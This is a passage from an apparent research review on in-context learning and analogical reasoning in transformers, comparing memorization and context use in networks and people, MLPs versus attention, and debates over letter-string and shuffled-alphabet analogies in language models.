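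With three fitted constants, the model predicted the networks' outputs very well, including under conditions not used for fitting. Across variations in network width, sequence length and task size, the mean $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The model also predicted that the time until generalization disappears would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The urn results matched this prediction except for the last two measured times, a departure that Wurgaft and colleagues attribute to their learning-rate schedule.

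The researchers supplied the two strategies in advance, though, so the model predicts how a network will mix them but not how it carries them out. Its explanation also doesn't fit perfectly with the one in the Markov chain paper. Slowing the induction circuit doubled the threshold, but it changes neither the fit nor the complexity of any strategy. The fitted constants might account for such a change, since they partly describe how the network learns. In that case, some of the preference for simplicity in the model may just be a difference in learning speed.

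### The same trade-off in people

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave a version of Reddy's task to 530 people and to small transformers. Each trial showed a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the central picture, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. Participants had to either discover this "+3 steps" rule from feedback or memorize a digit for each picture.

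Each group had 150 training trials, but the groups differed in how often pictures recurred. The group with the most diverse training saw a new central picture on every trial, while the group with the most repetitive training saw the same one on 139 trials. All groups did well by the end of training, but they had learned different things.

| | People, diverse training | People, repetitive training |
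|---|---|---|
| New pictures, with a copy in the ring | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| Familiar pictures, with no copy in the ring | 7.3% | 97.4% |

Chance accuracy was 10%. The transformers, which had two attention layers with one head each, showed the same trade-off more sharply. After diverse training, they were nearly perfect on new pictures and at chance on remembered ones, and repetitive training produced the reverse. The human results replicated in a second sample of 120 people.

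In the test with new pictures, which the researchers called "in-context", the learner applied the "+3 steps" rule it had acquired during training, and the ring supplied only the digit. An exemplar-based learner would also find an identical picture and read off its label, and unlike in the partial-exposure test, no trial set partial resemblance against a rule. The result shows when learners use the context but not how they generalize from it, so it doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' finding that small transformers generalize from the context by similarity to examples.

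The 2022 paper on data distributions reported that one network could both memorize and use the context if a few items were very common and most were rare. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiments, no transformer did both well at the intermediate level of repetition, even with up to ten layers and four heads per layer. Some memorized and others used the context. When half of the trials were diverse and half were repetitive, however, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned both strategies.

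This counts against both a single basic mechanism and the idea that one strategy must always displace the other. Text contains a lot of repetition and a lot of variety, and language models have hundreds of attention heads or more, so they could easily develop both strategies. In language models, induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads, which is consistent with this, although the small networks here are too simple to explain why.

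The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who had the diverse trials first did better on new pictures than people who had the repetitive trials first, and they remembered familiar pictures equally well. The advantage on new pictures was the only significant difference among the four orders tested in people. The paper's methods section labels the two orders the opposite way from its main text and figures, presumably by mistake. The transformers mostly kept whichever strategy they had learned last and forgot the other. The comparison is uneven, because people had 120 trials in this experiment, while the standard training for the transformers was 5,000 steps of 128 sequences each. The transformers' much longer training makes it less surprising that they lost what they had learned earlier.

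The researchers also compared how people and transformers solve the task. A transformer that had learned the rule used an induction circuit that copied information about each picture three steps ahead instead of one. To track people's attention, the researchers blurred the screen except for a small area around the mouse pointer. After diverse training, people usually moved the pointer first to the matching picture and then to its digit. But almost anyone who follows the rule on a blurred screen has to look in that order, so this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield themselves warn against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

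### Networks without attention

In the same experiments, neither plain MLPs nor LSTMs learned to use the ring. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, also used a version of Reddy's task but reached almost the opposite conclusion about MLPs. With enough computation, their MLPs did about as well as transformers on classification and linear regression. Like transformers, they switched from memorizing to using the prompt as the training data became more diverse, though they needed somewhat more diversity to switch.

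Several differences could explain the conflict. In Tong and Pehlevan's main classification test, each prompt had eight labeled items from only two clusters, so the test item had four close matches, while on the ring it had only one. The MLPs in that study also tended to stall for a while at merely choosing between the labels in the prompt, and improved only with more computation. The MLPs that failed on the ring had only as many weights as a tiny transformer, and may never have gotten past this stage.

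Prompt length also matters. In regression, Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs failed completely with more than 26 demonstrations, while transformers stayed close to the best possible error. In *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024), Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that MLPs improved with more training tasks but not with more demonstrations in the prompt, while transformers improved with both.

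A likely reason is that an MLP receives the whole prompt as one long vector and has separate weights for every position, so it must learn separately how to compare the test item with each demonstration. Attention applies the same comparison to all of them. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested something close to this by giving an MLP an extra input, a similarity-weighted sum of the demonstrations computed without trained weights. The MLP then improved with more demonstrations too. They also fixed all of a transformer's query, key and value matrices so that they left their inputs unchanged, and it still did about as well as a standard transformer on several regression tasks. For these tasks, attention seems to be useful because it compares items, and the network hardly needs to learn what to compare.

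Retrieval may depend less on attention than matching does. A network can recognize a familiar task by keeping a running average of the evidence, without comparing the test item with each demonstration. Gibson and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network could implement their task-recognition circuit. This might explain why LSTMs, which are recurrent, failed on the ring but did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset, where recognizing a familiar kind of text was enough.

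In theory, MLPs can also learn in context. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves that MLPs with trainable activation functions, like transformers, can approximate any continuous function that maps a context and a test item to a prediction. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, the error of MLP classifiers falls at the best possible rate. Any advantage of transformers must then come from learning such functions more easily, since both architectures can approximate them.

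Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that MLPs can't apply abstract templates to tokens missing from training, but Tong and Pehlevan reply that the proof assumes an unusual input, in which every token has its own separate slot in the vector. Most networks first convert tokens into dense vectors, which the proof doesn't cover. Tong and Pehlevan trained an MLP with dense vectors to judge whether two tokens were the same, using half of the vocabulary, and tested it on the other half. It did clearly better than chance when the full vocabulary had more than about 500 tokens, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,000. This makes it less surprising that Li and Webb's MLP learned abstract patterns, and suggests that attention makes sameness easier to learn but isn't required for it.

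Part of the disagreement is only about definitions. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) trained MLPs to predict the 40th value of a function from 39 examples and found that they generalized much as transformers do. The paper does not count this as in-context learning, because an MLP accepts only a fixed number of examples, while a transformer predicts after each one.

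## Whether few-shot learning is analogical reasoning

Whether few-shot learning depends on analogical reasoning is also partly a matter of definition, because any few-shot prompt can easily be described as an analogy. The demonstrations are the source, or familiar case, and the test item is the target. This description fits letter-string problems especially well, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. In one problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the task is to make the same change to "i j k l". Most people answer "i j k m".

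| Part of an analogy | In a few-shot prompt | In the letter-string problem |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The demonstrations | "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" |
| Target | The test item | "i j k l" |
| Relation within the source | How the answer follows from the input | The next letter of the alphabet replaces the last letter |
| Correspondence | Which part of the test item has which role | l corresponds to d |
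| Conclusion | The predicted answer | "i j k m" |

The description also fits prompts that need no analogy. To label a movie review, a model can copy the label of the most similar review without representing any relation within a demonstration. To complete "Egypt:" after two countries and their capitals, it can just recognize a relation it learned in training. Few-shot learning is literally analogical reasoning if the model represents how the parts of a demonstration are related, matches them by role to the parts of the test item, and uses this match to get its answer. Structure-mapping theory uses the same criteria for analogy in people. Some few-shot tasks probably meet these criteria and others don't, so the most useful tests are those that a model can't solve using surface resemblance or stored facts.

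Researchers usually call letter-string problems zero-shot, because the prompt contains no other solved problems. But each problem includes one solved pair, so it is also a few-shot prompt with a single demonstration. The dispute over these problems is therefore partly about in-context learning.

### Letter strings and shuffled alphabets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the newest version of GPT-3 at the time with students. They designed one set of problems, the Digit Matrices, so that it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Each problem is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 students. It also beat the average of 57 students on letter strings, and the kinds of problem that were hard for the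 students were mostly hard for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.7).

Stories were an exception. Given one story and two candidates, students were much better than GPT-3 at choosing the candidate with the same causal structure. When the stories involved different characters and objects, GPT-3 was not reliably better than chance.

In 2023, Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that some of the problems might resemble text on the internet. They shuffled the alphabet to make the letter strings less familiar. A simple problem with their alphabet, shown here only in part, looks like this:

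```
Alphabet: x y l k w b ... t n j r q a ...
x y l k -> x y l w
t n j r -> ?
```

The answer is "t n j q", because q follows r in this alphabet. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so k becomes b and r becomes a. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such problems than on ordinary letter strings. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same in early 2024. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell's 136 human participants averaged 75.3%, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4.

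In their 2024 reply, Webb and colleagues pointed out that resemblance to text on the internet can't explain success on the Digit Matrices, because those problems were new. They also argued that a shuffled alphabet adds a separate difficulty, since the solver has to convert letters into positions, and language models are bad at counting. To test this, they gave one-step problems to 99 people and two-step problems to 97 others. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people on both. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it typically used to find the letters' positions, did not differ significantly from people.

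Plain GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, so some of the improvement may come from the written reasoning rather than the code. The version with code was also tested on only 60 problems of each kind, which is a small sample for concluding that it performs as well as people.

Counting also seems unnecessary for the one-step successor problem, because the model can find r in the listed alphabet and read off the next letter, much as an induction head would. In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) asked models directly for the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet, and the models were mostly right. So they could do the lookup but often failed to use it in the analogy. A defender could answer that a whole problem takes several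 lookups, and small error rates add up.

In the same study, which had 263 participants, people's advantage over GPT-4 shrank as the problems got harder. Across all alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems and GPT-4 solved 45%. Changing the alphabet hardly affected people's accuracy on these problems but lowered the models' accuracy, most of all when symbols replaced the letters. Some problems also required one or more generalizations, such as from single letters to pairs of letters. People solved 36% of the problems with one generalization and GPT-4 solved 27%. With three generalizations, people solved 26% and GPT-4 solved 20%. People were therefore robust mainly on easy analogies.

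Lewis and Mitchell also changed the Digit Matrices. In one variant the blank could be in any cell, and in another, symbols replaced the digits in problems that didn't depend on numerical order.

| | Original | Blank in any cell | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models did not depend on familiar digits, but their accuracy dropped when the blank was moved from the last cell. GPT-4 could parse the format, since it correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. The drop may have occurred because a model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the sequence, but has to use later cells to fill an earlier blank. Someone who has worked out the relations among the cells can apply them in any direction. This result is harder to explain as a problem with counting, and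 it suggests that the models' success on the original grids came partly from continuing patterns in a familiar direction.

A similar weakness appeared in story problems. Lewis and Mitchell split the original data by answer order and found that GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 11 when it came second. All these tests used simple prompts, without step-by-step reasoning.

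### From words to invented symbols

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, used prompts that looked more like ordinary few-shot prompts. Each line pairs a word with an arbitrary string of symbols. In an easy example, "square" is three capital C's, "rectangle" is three lowercase c's, and "circle" is two capital C's, so "oval" should be two lowercase c's. They tested 194 students and several language models. The three best models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B, were not significantly worse than the students on the basic task.

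One harder type of prompt, here shortened, requires combining several relations:

```
glove => X # X
torso => V
head => M
shirt => V # V
hat =>
```

The torso and shirt examples show that a garment's symbol is the symbol of the body part it covers, written twice with "#" in between. The hat covers the head, whose symbol is M, so the answer is "M # M". A vote among the demonstrations' answers can't produce it. Someone who ignored the words and only completed symbol patterns would be right about 25% of the time. Students and Claude 3 got about 70%, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B got about 35%.

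Claude 3's result is some of the better evidence for schema induction in the strict sense. The model had surely learned in training that hats go on heads, and its training data probably included symbols repeated around a separator. But the link between the two was invented for the experiment, so the model had to get it from the prompt to answer correctly. However, the evidence comes from only eight different questions, and from models that performed very differently from one another.

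Other variations suggest that people and models solve even the basic task in different ways. When Musker and colleagues shuffled the lines within a prompt, people did as well as before, but all three models got much worse. The symbolic induction heads in Llama-3.1 70B seem to find roles largely by position, which would work poorly on shuffled lines. But nobody has traced these heads in this task, so their link to the models' drop in performance is only a guess.

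Unrelated words also lowered the models' accuracy more than the students'. With no words, people and GPT-4 could complete the symbol pattern about 90% of the time. When Musker and colleagues put random words in front of the symbols, accuracy fell from its level on the basic task by about 15 points for the students, 50 for Claude 3 and 60 for GPT-4. The students could tell that the words were useless and ignore them, whereas the models apparently kept treating them as if they might be relevant.

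A second study required participants to work out which properties of the words mattered. For animals, the number of symbols might match the number of legs, and the type of symbol might depend on whether the animal was a mammal. The best model did at least as well as people in every condition, and better when two properties had to be combined. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models offer a "how-possibly" explanation of human analogy, meaning one way it could arise, but probably not the way it does in people.

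### Models of 2026

The models in these disputes are now old. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on the shuffled-alphabet problems from the 2024 reply, with 600 problems for each step size.

| Model | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
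| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human average on the two-step problems, which was 51.5% in the earlier study. GPT-4's failure was evidently not due to a general limit of language models. This supports the reply's conclusion, since the newer models can solve the analogies that the critics chose.

The result is less informative about in-context learning within a single pass through the network. GPT-5.4 has adjustable reasoning effort, and even the low setting, at which it scored 89.3% on the one-step problems, allows some reasoning before the answer. A model that reasons in text can look up the letters one at a time, which helps in much the same way as the code helped GPT-4. The newer models may also have seen the shuffled alphabet in training, since all the problems use the same one and it has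 been public since at least 2024. Testing with a freshly shuffled alphabet would rule this out.

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 63% of the two-step problems overall but only 3% of those that required finding and replacing a wrong letter. All six tasks require carrying a change from one string to another, so this difference probably depends more on the particular operation than on a general ability to make analogies.

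Analogies between distant subjects may still be harder for models. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built 200 puzzles for *ARCANA* from everyday objects and physical events, each with three to five demonstrations on colored grids. In one, ice that touches hot water turns into cold water, and the number of cells stays the same. A person who recognizes melting already knows most of the rule. Undergraduates solved the puzzles reliably, while a range of language models did clearly worse. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 story benchmark, where models did well when surface and structure pointed to the same answer but struggled when the analogy was not apparent on the surface.

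The gap on the grids has several possible causes. Some puzzles depend on recognizing shapes, such as a cat's ears and tail, which are hard to see in a text description of a grid. When several rules fit the demonstrations, the designers accepted only the one most natural to people, so a model could infer a valid rule and still be marked wrong. Some puzzles are hard for people too; only one of six participants solved the one based on Kepler's second law.

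### Analogies learned in training

Behavior alone can't establish how a transformer carries a relation from one domain to another. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning studied this in small networks, mostly with facts that the networks had learned in their weights. An analogy of this kind connects facts the network already knows, whereas a few-shot prompt supplies the source of the analogy in its text. The two mechanisms might be related, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

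In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) created two sets of ten entities. Labeled relations connected the entities within each set. The second set had the same relations as the first, so each entity had a counterpart with the same role in the other set. The network learned individual relations, chains of two relations, and most of the pairings between counterparts, which were marked by a special token. It then had to name an entity's counterpart when that pairing had been left out of training.

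A transformer with one layer and one attention head first memorized the training facts, then learned to combine two relations in new chains, and only later completed the analogies. Its solution had two parts. The embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the entities at the input, became arranged in similar ways for the two sets. The network could then go from an entity $e_s$ to its counterpart $e_t$ by adding a fixed vector $f$ for the special token:

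$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

Suppose the sun is at (1, 2) and a planet at (4, 1), while the nucleus is at (1, 7) and an electron at (4, 6). Adding (0, 5) takes the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. A network that learned this step from the sun and the nucleus can therefore get from the planet to the electron without training on that pair. If the electron were at (9, 3), the same step would lead to the wrong point. The addition is simple, but it is difficult to arrange the entities by role so that it works.

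Minegishi and colleagues measured the arrangement by the squared distances between counterparts, which fell before the network's analogies improved. Attention from the special token to the entity also increased early. As performance rose, the vector $f$ came to point from each entity towards its counterpart. The last measurement matters most, because counterparts could move closer together without the same vector separating each pair.

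Analogy was much more sensitive to the training conditions than composition was. It never appeared with only 100 types of relation, perhaps because that was too few to give each entity a distinctive role. With 1,000 types it sometimes appeared and then vanished. The default test used only one pair, a tenth of the ten counterparts. The two sets also used identical labels for their relations, so the network didn't have to learn that a relation in one domain corresponds to a differently named relation in another, as a person must when comparing an army with rays.

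To look for the same process within a prompt, Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters a description of two sets of made-up entities with the same relations, and asked for the counterpart of one entity. In the later layers, the vectors for counterparts moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed a similar pattern. So the change that occurred in the small network during training seems to occur across the layers of a language model. The evidence is only correlational, as they acknowledge. The model might align the counterparts because it has already found the answer, and activation patching would be needed to rule this out.

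Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied a simpler inference. A model learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting and that sofas are furniture, and then has to infer that chairs are furniture. They proved that, in a simplified transformer, learning these facts together gives chairs and sofas nearly the same internal representation. Whatever the model learns about sofas then carries over to chairs.

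Whether the inference works depends on the order in which the model learns the facts. If it learns the shared use first, the representations align before it learns the category, and the inference works. The inference fails if the model learns that sofas are furniture before it learns that they are for resting, because the representations stay separate. The proof assumes that only the last layer changes in the second stage of training, which makes this failure more likely, but the same order also gave the worst results in experiments without that restriction.

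| Model | All facts together | Shared use first | Category first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The last three models were language models that had probably already learned that chairs are furniture, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores.

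Xu and colleagues call this analogical reasoning, but in Gentner's terms it is closer to literal similarity. The chair and the sofa share one property, and the model predicts that they share another, as people do when they infer that sparrows have hollow bones because robins do. Xu and colleagues reply that their definition also covers relations if the objects being compared are pairs of things. That is true, but their experiments didn't test such cases. The results are better evidence that transformers generalize by learned similarity than that they map roles.

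The order effect doesn't transfer directly to prompts either. It arises because learning one fact changes the weights the model uses to learn the next. In a prompt, the weights stay fixed and the test item can attend to all the earlier facts at once. Language models are often sensitive to the order of demonstrations, but this sensitivity needs a different explanation.

### Whether models need help to form a schema

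If language models formed good schemas from demonstrations on their own, asking them to write one out should add little. *Schema for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in science, statistics and finance. For each question, the model received one solved example that was essentially the same as the question, similar to it or different from it. In the main comparison, the example included step-by-step reasoning. In the schema condition, the model also described the new problem in general terms, retrieved an abstract outline of how to solve such problems, and combined it with the example before answering.

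The schema condition raised accuracy by an average of about 5.1 percentage points across seven models. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.0% in science, from 44.7% to 51.1% in statistics and from 36.0% to 40.3% in finance. Five of the seven models improved. The researchers infer that language models show "schema dormancy", meaning that they can use a relevant schema when prompted but don't activate it on their own.

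The gain is real, but the inference doesn't follow, because the schema condition makes the model restate the problem and produce more text before it answers, which might help whether or not the text contains a schema. A fairer control would have the model write equally long and orderly notes without an abstract pattern, or use a schema from an unrelated problem. Four other outlines, including one based on listing facts, also outperformed the example with reasoning. This could mean that many schemas help, or that any structured preparation does.

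The effect of similarity raises another doubt. A schema should be most valuable when the example looks different from the new problem but has the same structure. Here the gain was largest, at 6.5 points, when the example was essentially the same as the question, and it shrank as the examples became less similar. The schema method did worse when the example came from biology and the questions from chemistry and physics. The "different" examples may not have shared any useful structure, so the experiment wasn't a clear test of distant analogies. Its results are equally consistent with the procedure making a model use a close example more thoroughly.

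Low accuracy also can't show that a schema is absent, because the model may have formed one and applied it badly. This happened in the networks that inferred the right hidden variable but extrapolated poorly. Researchers found that Llama-3.1 70B formed representations of abstract roles without being asked for a schema. The patterns in that study were much simpler than graduate-level science questions, so both findings may be right. Models probably form simple schemas unaided and use complicated ones better when they write them out.

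Chen and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a vague passage about washing clothes. People in a 1972 experiment remembered this passage better when they knew its subject. Adding the words "Washing Machine" made the model's attention more concentrated. But any informative word can change where a model attends, so this result doesn't show that the words activated a schema.

### The radiation problem, given to a model

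Webb and colleagues also tried Gick and Holyoak's radiation problem on GPT-3 in their 2022 study. Given only the problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumor. When it was first given the story of the general and the fortress, it suggested converging rays and could explain that the army corresponded to the rays. When two unrelated stories accompanied the fortress story, it suggested the injection again. With a hint to consider the earlier stories, it returned to converging rays.

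This closely resembles the human pattern, in which people can map the story onto the problem but often fail to notice that it applies. It also shows that noticing can be hard for a model when the prompt isn't laid out as a list of demonstrations. But the evidence comes from a few trial prompts, not a measured success rate. GPT-3 may well have read the solution in training, since the problem is famous. Its failure without the story shows that any memory of the solution wasn't enough, but the story might have worked by helping the model recall the published answer. Similar results with source stories from another study make this somewhat less likely.

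In a task from research on children, GPT-3 read a story about a genie who moved jewels between bottles, then had to work out how to move gumballs between two bowls using simple materials. When asked for the analogy, it named all the main correspondences, but it still couldn't devise a workable method. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the mapping failed.

For schema induction, the more important human result is that comparing two stories helps people more than reading one. The closest parallel in few-shot learning is choosing demonstrations that share an underlying idea with the test item. *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?* (Štefánik and Kadlčík, 2022) compared three such demonstrations with three random ones. Most models of the time did not benefit consistently, and larger ones were no better at it. T0, a pair of models trained on many question-answering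 tasks, was an exception and benefited in seven of eight tests. These models are now very old, and the experiment didn't vary the number of demonstrations or ask the models to compare them.

A closer test would use an invented principle in place of the convergence solution. Some prompts would contain two stories that illustrate the principle, and others would contain one such story and an unrelated one to keep the total length equal. The model would then try to solve a problem from a different subject, with or without an instruction to compare the stories first. If two stories helped much more than one even without the instruction, and the model failed without any story, this would be good evidence that it forms schemas by comparison. More demonstrations usually help language models, but they can do so just by making a familiar task easier to recognize.

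People also keep what they learn from an analogy. Someone who has formed the convergence schema may use it weeks later on another problem. GPT-3, however, returned to its original answer when the fortress story was removed from the prompt. Its weights had not changed, so it would have to infer the pattern again each time.
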